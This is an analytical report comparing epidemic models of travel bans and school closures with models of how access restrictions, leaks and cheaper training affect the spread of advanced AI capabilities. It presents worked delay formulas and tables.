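Later bans aimed at new variants often came too late and missed routes the virus was taking. Iraq banned travel from India in April 2021 to keep out the Delta variant. Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025) used virus genomes to reconstruct the variant's movements in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*, and estimated that it had entered Iraq in early February. They attributed about 12 introductions to Southern Asia and seven to Western Asia, which suggests that travellers also brought it through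 neighbouring countries. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* describes a similar problem in England, where restrictions covered passengers from southern Africa while a growing number of cases came from outbreaks in other countries.

### Counting cases on a fixed date

A delay can look like prevention if researchers stop counting before the delayed epidemic is over. Epstein and colleagues' results show how large the error can be. These are the worldwide totals for the cities in their model, in millions of cases, for a pandemic that begins in Hong Kong in July:

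| | After 6 months | After 12 months | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 324 | 414 | 414 |
| 95% cut in air travel | 132 | 410 | 416 |

After six months the restriction seems to have prevented 59% of cases. By the end it has prevented none.

Chong and Zee's simulations of Hong Kong can mislead in the same way. Without restrictions, the epidemic was nearly over after seven months, and its final attack rate was 58%. Mateus and colleagues list the seven-month rate as 28% with a 90% cut on all routes and under 5% with a 99% cut. (They label these figures as percentages of the uncontrolled value, but they make sense only as attack rates, because restricting sea travel, which changed very little, is listed as 55%.) The 99% cut moved the peak by about 12 weeks, past the date of the count, and neither cut reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%. Someone who saw only the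 seven-month figures would wrongly conclude that the 99% cut had prevented more than nine in ten infections.

The mistake is easy to pass on. In their table of effects on case numbers, Mateus and colleagues list totals from Epstein and colleagues, such as 132 million, without mentioning that these are six-month counts.

Estimates of prevented cases can be too high for a related reason. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Canada's restrictions against new COVID-19 variants prevented about 995 introductions of the virus and 970,000 cases, mostly through the ban on flights from India. This is the most favourable result among the COVID-19 studies here, and McLaughlin and colleagues describe it as an upper bound if their assumptions fail. They assume, for example, that introductions act independently.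 But Roberts and colleagues showed that infections are often overdetermined, so some of the people spared by a blocked introduction may have caught the virus from another one, during the study period or after it ended in March 2022.

A fixed date is the right choice if something important happens on that date. Epstein and colleagues also simulated a vaccination campaign that protected 0.1% of the remaining susceptible people each day. For the pandemic in the table, vaccination alone reduced the total in American cities from 102 million cases to 73 million. The travel restriction alone prevented no cases, but adding it to vaccination reduced the total to 57 million because the delay gave the campaign time to reach more people before they were infected.

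Delay can also do harm. When the simulated pandemic began in Hong Kong in January, the United States had a small first wave and then a large one the following winter, when influenza spreads more easily. The restriction cut American cases in the first six months from 18 million to 3 million, which left more people susceptible in winter. This made the winter wave larger and, without vaccination, raised total American cases by 16%.

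### When a closed border holds

The logarithmic formula applies when a restriction lets some infected people through while the epidemic at the source keeps growing. If a border is almost completely closed, the epidemic abroad may end before anyone brings the disease in and starts an outbreak.

A strict enough travel restriction can prevent an outbreak instead of just delaying it. Suppose, for example, that 5,000 infected travellers would reach a country over the whole course of an epidemic abroad. A 99% cut would leave an average of 50, a 99.9% cut five, and a 99.99% cut half a traveller. In the SIR model with an R0 of 2, each arrival has a one in two chance of starting a large outbreak. The country's chance of escaping one is therefore practically zero with a 99% cut, 8% with a 99.9% cut and 78% with a 99.99% cut. A small or remote place would receive fewer infected visitors to begin with,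 so a weaker restriction can be enough. Wood and colleagues calculated that an isolated town of 1,000 people would probably avoid an outbreak if it reduced travel in each direction to about one person every ten days.

Large, well-connected countries are in a much worse position. Bajardi and colleagues calculated how many other areas each infected area would infect, an R0 for places instead of people. Because a few airports have so many connections, this number stayed above 1 unless the cut in travel was extreme or the disease was barely contagious.

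Some islands have kept infections out for months or years. Ryu and colleagues describe a study of 11 South Pacific territories during the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. Four of them imposed strict border controls, including five to seven days of quarantine for ships, and kept influenza out for between three and 30 months. They also had lower death rates than the islands without such controls. Australia delayed the same pandemic by a year, according to Wood and colleagues. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New Zealand combined border restrictions with strict measures at home. It had no sustained local spread until the Delta variant arrived, as McLaughlin and colleagues note, and by then vaccines were in use.

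These closures were early, nearly total and long. Ryu and colleagues doubt that many countries could repeat them, since even isolated islands need to import food and medicine. Small gaps in a closure can also greatly shorten the delay. Australia's borders were almost completely closed in 2021, yet Gangavarapu and colleagues estimated a median delay of 49 days in Delta's arrival.

Travel restrictions that let some infections through may still delay the peak long enough for vaccination to begin, if other measures slow the spread inside the border. In Chong and Zee's model, cutting travel by 99% on all routes delayed Hong Kong's peak by 12 weeks. Treating some patients with antiviral drugs and admitting others to hospital hardly delayed it at all. Combining all these measures delayed it by about five months, until after the tenth month of the pandemic. Hong Kong's actual vaccination programme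 began about nine months after the first case abroad, by which time the city's epidemic would already have peaked without control measures.

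## Evidence on school closures from simulations and real epidemics

Closing schools, like closing borders, leaves other routes for a disease to spread. In most simulations that include these routes, as in the simple model, closing schools lowers the peak more than the attack rate, but the size of both effects varies widely between simulations.

### What 45 simulation studies found

*The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics* (Jackson, Mangtani and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 45 simulation studies published by October 2012. Thirty of them used individual-based models, which follow simulated people through homes, schools and workplaces. Closures typically lowered the peak number of new infections by 20–60%. They usually reduced the attack rate by less, between 0 and 40%, and several studies found a reduction of under 10% or none. In most models, closures also delayed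 the peak, usually by no more than one to three weeks.

Some results were very different. In a few models, closing schools cut the attack rate by 90% or more, which prevented most infections rather than delaying them. In one, the date of the peak didn't change, and in a few, the peak came earlier. These earlier peaks were generally lower and flatter than the peaks without closures, probably because infections stopped growing when schools closed and never rose above the level they had already reached.

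### R0, timing and duration

Closures worked better against less infectious strains. In one of the reviewed models, the peak fell by 78% with an R0 of 1.5, by 48% with an R0 of 2 and by 32% with an R0 of 2.5. *Developing guidelines for school closure interventions* (Halder, Kelso and Milne, 2010) found the same pattern in a simulation of Albany, an Australian town of about 30,000 people. With the best timing, an eight-week closure reduced the share of people who fell ill from 33% to 19% when R0 was 1.5, but only from 59% to 54% when it was 2.5.

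When R0 is low, blocking only part of transmission can be enough to make an outbreak shrink. *Economic Evaluation of Individual School Closure Strategies* (Wong, Goldsman and Tsui, 2016) simulated the 2009 pandemic in Hong Kong with an R0 of only 1.1, so blocking about a tenth of transmission was enough. In the simulation, each school closed separately once it had a few confirmed cases. The best version of this strategy prevented 80% of infections, and even one-week closures reduced the attack rate from 9% to under 4%. Closing only kindergartens, whose pupils make up about 2% of the population, had almost no effect.

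The best time to close schools depends on how long they will stay closed. A short closure at the start of an epidemic ends while most children are still susceptible. In Halder and colleagues' simulated town, a two-week closure with an R0 of 2 or more reduced illness most when officials waited until doctors were diagnosing about 80 cases a day. An eight-week closure with an R0 of 2.5 worked best when it began at one diagnosed case a day. This is consistent with the simple model. Each case in the simulation infected others after about 2.2 days on average, so eight weeks covered about 25 rounds of infection, long enough for much of the epidemic to happen while schools were closed.

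Jackson and colleagues found little extra benefit from closures longer than eight weeks, although permanent closures did more than temporary ones in all five studies that compared them. In one model, a four-day closure had almost no effect on the attack rate, while a seven-day closure reduced it by 15%. In another, closing schools for two weeks once 1% of the population was infected raised the peak by 13% when R0 was 2.4. A single closure can't raise the peak in the plain SIR model, so this result must depend on the more detailed population the researchers simulated.

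### What children do during a closure

*Targeted Social Distancing Designs for Pandemic Influenza* (Glass et al., 2006) simulated influenza in an American town of 10,000 people under several assumptions about children's behaviour. The strain had an R0 of about 1.6, and schools closed once ten people had symptoms. The table gives averages for the simulations in which an epidemic developed.

| Children's behaviour | Total infected | Infected at the peak | Day of the peak |
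|---|---|---|---|
| Schools stay open | 5,018 | 703 | 36 |
| Schools close, household contacts double | 3,916 | 329 | 48 |
| Schools close, all contacts outside school double | 5,898 | 894 | 35 |
| Schools close, 90% of children stay at home | 361 | 45 | 17 |
| Schools close, 50% of children stay at home | 1,630 | 94 | 49 |

Closing schools more than halved the peak and delayed it by 12 days if children had more contact only with their own households. If they also doubled their contacts with friends, neighbours and strangers, the closure raised the peak by 27% and the attack rate by 18%. Only 19% of infections in the uncontrolled epidemic happened in schools, compared with about 40% in households and 25% among extended families and neighbours, so the doubled contacts more than replaced the transmission that the closure prevented.

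In a simulation by Glass and colleagues, keeping most children at home for the rest of the pandemic prevented 93% of infections. The peak came 19 days earlier than in the uncontrolled epidemic because the outbreak was already dying out. The researchers assumed that these children had twice as many household contacts, so the benefit came from reducing their contacts elsewhere as well as at school.

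Few modellers had data showing which of these assumptions was right. Jackson and colleagues found that three of the 45 studies estimated the change in contacts by fitting a model to case numbers from periods when schools were open and closed, and two used surveys of contacts in term time and holidays. The rest mostly assumed that contacts among children fell or disappeared, and that other contacts stayed the same or increased.

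Surveys suggest that children replace only some of the contacts they lose. *School Closures and Student Contact Patterns* (Jackson, Mangtani and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of pupils at an English secondary school that had closed twice for a week during the 2009 pandemic. The average number of people a pupil spoke to in a day fell from 70 to 25 when the school closed. Pupils could still meet people from outside the school, but the survey found no clear change in those contacts. The survey was small, and pupils filled it in about two weeks after the school had reopened, so they may have forgotten some contacts.

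*The impact of unplanned school closure on children's social contact* (Brooks, Smith et al., 2020) reviewed 19 studies of unplanned closures lasting up to two weeks. Every study found that some children left home or mixed with people from other households, and in eight studies most children did. Total contacts still fell. At two Russian schools, for example, pupils' daily contacts dropped from 14.2 to 6.5. Their contacts with people aged 60 and over rose by 52%, which matters for a disease that mainly kills older people, although pupils still averaged less than one such contact a day.

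Children's contacts can rise again during a long school closure. Andrejko, Head and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal social contacts among school-aged children during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed families in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most schools stayed closed from March 2020 into the following spring. Between May and late summer, contacts outside the household rose from 1.0 to 2.5 a day for children aged 5–12, and from 0.8 to 2.1 for those aged 13–17. Parents had arranged childcare and children had started meeting elsewhere. California was also easing other restrictions, so the increase wasn't all a response to the school closure. Even so, a model that takes its contact rates from the first weeks of a closure will probably overestimate the effect of a year-long one.

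None of these surveys supports the assumption that children double all their other contacts. Jackson and colleagues concluded that closures were unlikely to increase attack rates dramatically, but they cited an estimate that the benefit would be minimal if contacts rose 1.5 times more in a pandemic closure than in ordinary school holidays. Much of the available data comes from holidays, when parents are not afraid of an epidemic and do not suddenly need childcare.

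### Influenza and COVID-19

Even if children replaced none of their school contacts, the effect of a closure would depend on how much transmission happens in schools. *A global assessment of the impact of school closure* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2022) estimated this effect for 177 countries and territories. The researchers combined estimates of who meets whom at home, school, work and elsewhere with the chance that a person of each age catches the disease from a contact. They then removed every school contact and left all others unchanged.

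Closing schools reduced R0 by 20–58% almost everywhere for the 2009 influenza strain, but for COVID-19 by only 2–5% in high-income countries and 1–11% elsewhere. Both calculations used the same contacts, but children were about twice as susceptible as young adults to the influenza strain and much less susceptible than adults to the early coronavirus. Wu and colleagues estimated that children aged 12 and under were about a quarter as likely to catch COVID-19 from a contact as people over 60.

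By the delay formula, if both diseases had an R0 of 2.5, a four-week closure at the start would delay an influenza epidemic by roughly 9 to 27 days and a COVID-19 epidemic in a high-income country by one or two days. Equally strict closures of the same schools could therefore gain about ten times as much time against influenza as against COVID-19.

These are upper estimates, since Wu and colleagues assumed that closing schools ended all school contacts and that no contacts elsewhere replaced them. When they removed only 60% of school contacts, their model came close to several estimates from real influenza outbreaks. It estimated that the 2009 summer holidays in the United Kingdom reduced transmission by 37%, compared with a published estimate of 35%. For the closure of kindergartens and primary schools in Hong Kong that year, it estimated 16%, compared with a published 13%. The model fits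 influenza well, but these comparisons don't test its assumptions about COVID-19. Those assumptions rest mainly on infections within households in China, where adults and children may have had different kinds of contact.

Wu and colleagues also simulated closing schools throughout a COVID-19 epidemic. In high-income countries, this reduced the attack rate by 5–14% if R0 was 2.5, and by 6–19% if other measures had already brought it down to 1.5. Closing schools can therefore reduce the attack rate more when other measures are already in place, especially if those measures have brought the average number of infections per case close to 1.

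### COVID-19 closures in 74 countries

Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, modelled what would have happened in 74 countries if schools had stayed open from 2020 to 2022. For each country, they fitted a compartmental model to reported deaths and, where available, to antibody surveys. The model included age groups, vaccination, the Delta and Omicron variants, and changes in movement recorded by mobile phones. A randomly varying factor accounted for other influences on transmission, such as mask-wearing. They then reran the fitted model with school contacts at their normal level.

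Closures lowered the peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries, according to the central estimates. The effect ranged from an 89% reduction in Brazil to a 19% increase in Indonesia. The estimated change in deaths ranged from a 73% fall in Thailand to a 7% rise in the United Kingdom, and closures appeared to have raised deaths in nine countries. The uncertainty was large, and the 95% interval for the change in hospital pressure was entirely below zero in only 13 countries. The interval for the change in deaths was entirely below zero in only 20.

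A delay can do harm. In the model, closing schools in Indonesia prevented a large wave in 2020, so fewer people were immune when the more dangerous Delta variant arrived in 2021. If schools had stayed open, the large Delta wave might not have happened. The closures reduced total infections but increased deaths. In the United Kingdom, the estimated increase in deaths had a different cause. Closures reduced infections overall but shifted some of them from children to people over 50, who were more likely to die.

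Longer closures didn't clearly save more lives. The Philippines and Honduras closed schools for the equivalent of more than 70 weeks and reduced deaths by an estimated 14% and 20%, while Japan closed them for five weeks and reduced deaths by 26%. These countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that short closures are better.

The largest estimated benefits are the hardest to accept. In the model, with schools open, Morocco would have had a single wave in 2020 with more infections and deaths than it actually had in three years. That assumes people would have behaved much as they did in the real, milder epidemic. If they had stayed at home or avoided crowds as deaths rose, the wave would have been smaller, and closing schools would have prevented fewer infections and deaths. Ragonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't model such reactions well. They did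 test a 20% increase in household contacts during closures, which reduced the estimated benefits in most countries but left the main conclusions broadly unchanged.

For richer countries, the results are closer to those of Wu and colleagues. Closures reduced infections and deaths by less than 10%, or increased them, in the United States and 25 of the 30 European countries. A 73% reduction in deaths is hard to reconcile with an R0 reduction of at most 11%, unless other measures had already brought transmission close to the threshold or the delay lasted until people were vaccinated.

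### When postponed deaths outnumber prevented ones

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London used an individual-based model to advise the British government. One of their tables showed, oddly, that adding school closures to certain other measures increased the total number of deaths. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the model to find out why.

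They compared two sets of measures, both lasting about three months. In the first, people with symptoms isolated, their households quarantined, and people over 70 reduced their contacts. The second added school closures. Their accepted manuscript, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, has these results for measures that began after 100 patients had needed intensive care:

| | Schools open | Schools closed |
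|---|---|---|
| Peak demand for intensive care beds | 62,000 | 51,000 |
| Deaths in the first wave | 177,000 | 75,000 |
| Deaths in the whole epidemic | 262,000 | 357,000 |

In the simulation, closing schools appeared to have prevented more than half of deaths by the end of the first wave, but by the end of the epidemic it had increased deaths by 36%. With schools open, many younger people caught the virus while people over 70 were still keeping their distance. Closing schools reduced the number of younger people infected during that period. A second wave then began among the young after schools reopened, and a third reached older people once they resumed normal contact. Doubling contacts within households made little difference, so the shift of contacts from school to home wasn't the main cause of the extra deaths.

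The result depends on ending all the measures on schedule and never bringing them back. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, called the scenario "probably unrealistic", and Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick made the same objection. Britain was already reimposing restrictions when the paper appeared in October 2020, and the model included no vaccine. Rice and colleagues didn't present their figures as a forecast. But the reanalysis shows that a closure can reduce deaths for months and still increase the final total if it delays infections until after the most vulnerable people lose their protection.

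Closures can also reduce severe illness among older people. *Optimization of school closures during an Omicron epidemic in Hong Kong* estimated that closing schools delayed the peak and reduced infections by 11%, deaths by 35%, and hospital admissions among people over 80 by 27%. Like the other estimates, these rely on a comparison with a simulated epidemic in which schools stayed open.

### Delay or prevention in real epidemics

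Real epidemics offer some evidence that school closures can prevent infections. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that closures reduced cases of pandemic influenza by 28% in Calgary, 35% in Edmonton and 52% in the Canadian province of Alberta. School holidays in France prevented an estimated 16–18% of seasonal influenza cases, with a larger effect among children than adults. The French estimate covers repeated breaks, whereas the theory of delay concerns a single early closure. Seasonal influenza also fades in spring, so some cases postponed by a winter holiday may never happen.

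The United Kingdom's experience in 2009 looks more like delay. Influenza declined during the summer holidays and rebounded when schools reopened. Some of the models in the review produced the same two peaks, but others stopped before schools reopened and so couldn't show a rebound. Short observation periods cause a similar problem in real data. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* compared 130 countries and linked stricter or earlier school closures to fewer deaths in the first weeks of the pandemic. This is useful evidence of an early effect, but it can't show how many deaths were only delayed.

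A school closure usually lowers and delays the epidemic's peak. It reduces the attack rate by less, sometimes by almost nothing, so "delay without reduction" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Pure delay is most likely when the closure is early and short and the disease is highly infectious. Large reductions in the attack rate are plausible when R0 is low, children spread much of the disease, and schools stay closed for most of the epidemic or close again wherever cases appear.

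Simulations are good for identifying these conditions because researchers can change one assumption and hold the rest fixed. But they can't replace missing data on behaviour, and agreement among models is weak evidence when they share the same untested assumption. Retrospective estimates are based on what people did, but they still require a model of how the epidemic would have gone otherwise. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording contacts and cases in the same place at the same time. If researchers did this during a closure and after schools reopened, they could measure how much mixing had moved elsewhere and whether the infections returned.

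## Writing the same model for access to an AI capability

Epidemic models show clearly what a temporary closure can and can't do. To apply them to AI, we need to find a counterpart for each part of the model and check how well it fits. Some counterparts fit well, but others fail, mostly in ways that make pure delay more likely than it is with a disease. The derivations below are original to this report, and the numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

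| Epidemic model | Access to an AI capability | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people | People and organisations that want the capability but lack it | The group grows as the capability gets easier to use |
| Infected people | Holders | Holders don't recover |
| Contacts that pass on the disease | Leaks, thefts and shared logins | One public release reaches everyone at once |
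| Closure | Limits on who may use the model | Others can develop the capability with no contact at all |
| Contacts outside school | Outside channels | Some channels need no existing holder |
| Vaccine | Patches and other defences | They reduce harm, not the number of holders |
| Attack rate | Share of those who want the capability and ever get it | One holder may be enough for a catastrophe |

### Holders do not recover

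A person with influenza stops being infectious within days, but a person who has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely. Without recovery, the SIR model has only two groups. If H is the share of interested people who hold the capability, then

dH/dt = βH(1 − H)

where β is now the number of others to whom one holder would pass the capability each year if nobody else had it. As long as β is above zero, H rises until everyone who wants the capability has it. There is no herd immunity threshold and no overshoot for a well-timed restriction to prevent.

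The effect of a temporary restriction follows from rearranging the equation:

dH/(H(1 − H)) = β dt

The left side is the change in the logarithm of H/(1 − H), so that logarithm rises by β every year. A restriction that blocks a share c of transmission for D years reduces the total rise by c × β × D. Once the restriction ends, the spread needs c × D years to make up the difference, which gives

delay = c × D

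A two-year restriction that blocks 80% of transmission therefore delays all later spread by 1.6 years, whether it begins when there is one holder or a thousand. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated an equally strong closure, which caused a delay longer than the closure because infected people kept recovering during it. Starting the closure later also lowered the attack rate. In the capability model, which has no recovery, the delay can't exceed the length of the restriction, and changing the start date doesn't reduce the final number of holders.

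Hosted access is a partial exception, because the developer can end it. Anthropic has reported a US government directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A user who loses access is no longer a holder but keeps any attack code or list of flaws the model has already produced for them.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been released, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even an unreleased model may be impossible to remove with certainty. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival.

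Barnett also considers weights shared with a limited group. The authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people use and modify open-weight models without any central record, so researchers struggle to track where the models have gone. Health officials can estimate how many people a virus has infected by testing blood samples for antibodies, but there is no similar test for how many people hold a downloaded file.

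### Releases and independent development

A disease spreads from person to person, and each round of infection takes time. A closure can work because it interrupts those rounds. When a developer publishes a model's weights, access doesn't have to spread in rounds. Everyone with an internet connection can download the weights on the same day, so a release date describes this event better than a transmission rate does.

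However, downloading a model doesn't always make someone a holder. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, opened a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, but recommended running them on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Few small organisations have that many. Running a model is still far easier than creating one. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it.

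The more serious mismatch is that AI capabilities can be developed independently. An influenza epidemic can't start in a town that no infected person can visit, but a company with enough chips and skilled staff can build a capability without any contact with an existing holder. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this becomes possible for more people as training gets cheaper. Companies that spend the most on computing reach a new capability first, followed by businesses with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals and small research groups. Access limits on the original model don't stop this process, though they can slow it if they also keep the training methods secret.

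### Patches, vaccines and the number of holders

A vaccine slows an epidemic by removing people from the susceptible group. Patching a software flaw leaves fewer flaws to exploit for people who have an AI model that finds them, but it doesn't stop anyone from acquiring the model. The number of holders can therefore rise while the harm each could do falls.

The restricted model can also help produce the defence, as Mythos Preview does for Anthropic's partners, whereas closing a school doesn't help develop a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues add that efficiency gains help others catch up but also improve the leading developers' newest models. Defenders with access to those models could then have tools a generation newer than the attackers'.

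That advantage shrinks if the leading models stop improving at the task, and in some fields it may not help much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even an excellent model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

The number of holders is a reasonable measure of a capability's spread but can be a poor measure of its danger. The harm from influenza is roughly proportional to the number of infections, whereas a single holder of an AI capability might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one holder in a thousand would cause a catastrophe if able to, there is about a 10% chance that 100 holders chosen at random include at least one who would. The chance is 63% with 1,000 holders and over 99% with 5,000. Reducing the number from 10,000 to 5,000 would therefore halve the AI equivalent of the attack rate but make almost no difference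 to the risk.

Harm also depends on who the holders are, but fifty vetted software companies and fifty criminal groups add the same amount to H. For common crimes such as fraud, where more offenders mean more victims, the number of malicious holders may be a good guide to harm. For a single catastrophic attack, the date when the first malicious holder appears matters more.

### The Bass model of adoption

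Marketing researchers have a model that allows for both contact and independent acquisition. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of 11 kinds of long-lasting consumer goods. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought the product. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought it so far, then

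dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p is the rate at which people buy without influence from earlier buyers, and q is the strength of that influence. For an AI capability, p can represent independent development, and q can represent leaks and copying from existing holders. If p is zero, the equation is the same as the one for H, with q in place of β. If q is zero, everyone who lacks the capability has the same constant chance of acquiring it each year.

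The number of new adopters per year is highest when F reaches (q − p)/(2q), which is just under one half if p is small. The date of that peak is

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, the peak comes after 7.7 years. Reducing p to 0.001 delays the peak to 12.4 years. Both values of q and the higher value of p in the table are close to values researchers have found for consumer products. They aren't estimates for any AI capability.

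| | Peak of new adoption | New adopters per year at the peak | Adopted after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.5 | 7.7 years | 13.0% | 19% | 76% | 99.8% |
| p = 0.001, q = 0.5 | 12.4 years | 12.6% | 2% | 23% | 98% |
| p = 0.01, q = 0.25 | 12.4 years | 6.8% | 9% | 32% | 87% |

Cutting p tenfold has nearly the same effect as closing schools at the first case. The cut delays the peak by almost five years, barely lowers it, and leaves the eventual total unchanged. After five years it seems to have prevented nine in ten adoptions, but after 20 years the number of adoptions is almost the same as it would have been without the cut.

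In the model, halving q (copying between holders) delays the peak by as much as cutting p (independent development) tenfold. It also makes the peak about half as high and spreads adoption over a longer period, which could give defenders more time to respond to each new group of holders.

The Bass model fits gradual acquisition better than sudden releases. It has no term for the jump in F when a developer publishes the weights. It also keeps p constant, although independent development should become more common as it becomes cheaper. Three simpler calculations deal with these cases separately.

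### Delay when costs are falling

Suppose that reproducing a capability costs C today and that the cost falls continuously at rate g. After t years it is C × e^(−gt). A group with a budget B can afford the capability once the cost has fallen to B, which happens at

t = ln(C/B)/g

If a policy multiplies the cost by k, the logarithm rises by ln(k), and the group has to wait longer by

delay = ln(k)/g

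If the cost falls threefold each year, g is ln(3), or about 1.1. Each tenfold increase in the cost of the capability then delays access by 2.1 years. This delay has the same form as the delay from border controls, with falling costs in place of growing infections abroad.

The result depends heavily on g, and estimates of g differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest estimate here comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works.

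| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the figure comes from | Delay from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 2.7-fold | Analysis of 231 language models | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | The example above | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months |

These figures leave out falling chip prices. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed, this shortens the delay from 2.1 years to 1.6.

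Costs may fall more slowly than average for developers training small models. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design used computing 6.3 times as efficiently as an older one at one scale of training, and 26 times as efficiently at a scale 30 times larger. If other improvements follow this pattern, g is lower for small developers. Epoch AI also doubts the statistical assumptions behind many of the estimates, so the table is better evidence of how uncertain the delay is than of its length.

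The cost of running a model also affects how soon people can use weights they have already downloaded. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms. At the overall rate, someone who can afford only a tenth of today's price waits 12 to 17 months.

It is less clear what would multiply the cost of reproduction by ten. Limiting access to a finished model doesn't change the cost of training another one from scratch, but it can make imitation more expensive if the imitator needs the model's answers or the developer's methods. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities and needed only 3% of the computing. If an access limit removed such a shortcut completely, k would be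 about 33. With the cost falling threefold each year, the delay would be 3.2 years. In practice an imitator could probably use a competing model's answers, which would make the delay much shorter.

### Delay when outside channels stay open

Theft and leaks can happen whatever the level of costs. A simple way to represent them is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a channel has a constant hazard rate λ (lambda), the chance that nobody has used it successfully by time t is e^(−λt), and the average wait until someone does is 1/λ.

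With several independent channels, the chance that all of them are still unused is the product of the separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their rates, which gives

average wait = 1/(λ1 + λ2 + λ3 + ...)

Commey adds the rates in the same way and assumes a total of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, so their average wait is 1.05 years. Suppose that independent development contributes 0.40 of this total, distillation 0.25, theft 0.15 and a competitor's release 0.15. Preventing theft completely would lengthen the average wait by only about ten weeks, to 1.25 years. Preventing distillation as well would lengthen it to 1.8 years. Even perfect security can't extend it further while independent development and competitors' releases continue. Similarly, stricter air travel controls gained Hong Kong no time while land and sea routes stayed open.

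The time until attackers obtain the capability also varies widely around the average. At a rate of 0.95, there is an 8% chance that they obtain it within a month and a 15% chance that they still lack it after two years. A developer therefore couldn't judge the policy from one case.

Two assumptions probably make these figures too optimistic. Commey acknowledges that treating the channels as independent rules out common shocks. If someone published an effective training method, several channels could become easier at once, and closing one would gain less time than the formula implies. The other assumption is that the rates stay constant. Cutting a constant total rate to a tenth lengthens the average wait from about one year to more than ten. If the rate instead triples every year as development gets cheaper, the same cut adds at most 2.1 years, because growth in the rate offsets the cut, just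 as epidemic growth offsets restrictions at a border.

### Delay when an equivalent model is on its way

If a competitor will publish an equivalent open-weight model on a known date, anyone able to run it can become a holder from then on. Restricting the original model, however securely, therefore cannot delay the capability's spread past that date. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

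Leaks can make the actual delay shorter than the cap. If the outside channels have a total hazard rate of λ and the equivalent model arrives after c years, the average wait is the area under the curve e^(−λt) from now until c:

average wait = (1 − e^(−λc))/λ

With a rate of 0.95 a year and a cap of six months, this gives 0.40 years, or about 4.8 months. The table shows how much delay a developer would gain by reducing leakage.

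| Hazard rate of outside channels | No cap | Cap of 12 months | Cap of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 a year | 12.6 months | 7.7 months | 4.8 months |
| Half as high | 25 months | 9.6 months | 5.3 months |
| A tenth as high | 126 months | 11.4 months | 5.9 months |

Halving the hazard rate doubles the average wait if no equivalent model is on the way, but adds about two weeks if one will arrive in six months. Expensive security measures may therefore add little to the average delay when competitors are close behind.

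Stronger security also lowers the chance that attackers obtain the capability before the six months are over, from 38% at the higher rate to 5% at a tenth of that rate. If defenders need the full six months to distribute an important patch, stronger security could be well worth its cost even though it adds only a month to the average.

Policies that make training more expensive could move the cap itself. Under the delay formula, doubling the competitor's costs would delay its release by 7.6 months if costs fall threefold a year, but by only 3.6 months if they fall tenfold. This assumes that cost determines the release date. A competitor with enough money might pay more and publish on schedule.

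### Leaks from people with access

Contagion describes one channel well. People who already have access can pass it on, deliberately or by accident, so the number of leaks should grow with the number of holders. Suppose that each holder leaks independently at a rate of 2% a year. With N holders the total rate is 0.02 × N, and the average wait for the first leak is

1/(0.02 × N) years

This is one year for 50 holders and a tenth of that, or about five weeks, for 500. The last two columns of the table add an equivalent open-weight model that arrives after six months.

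| Holders | Average wait for the first leak | Average time before a leak or the equivalent model | Chance of a leak within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 5.7 months | 10% |
| 50 | 1 year | 4.7 months | 39% |
| 200 | 3 months | 2.6 months | 86% |
| 500 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 99% |

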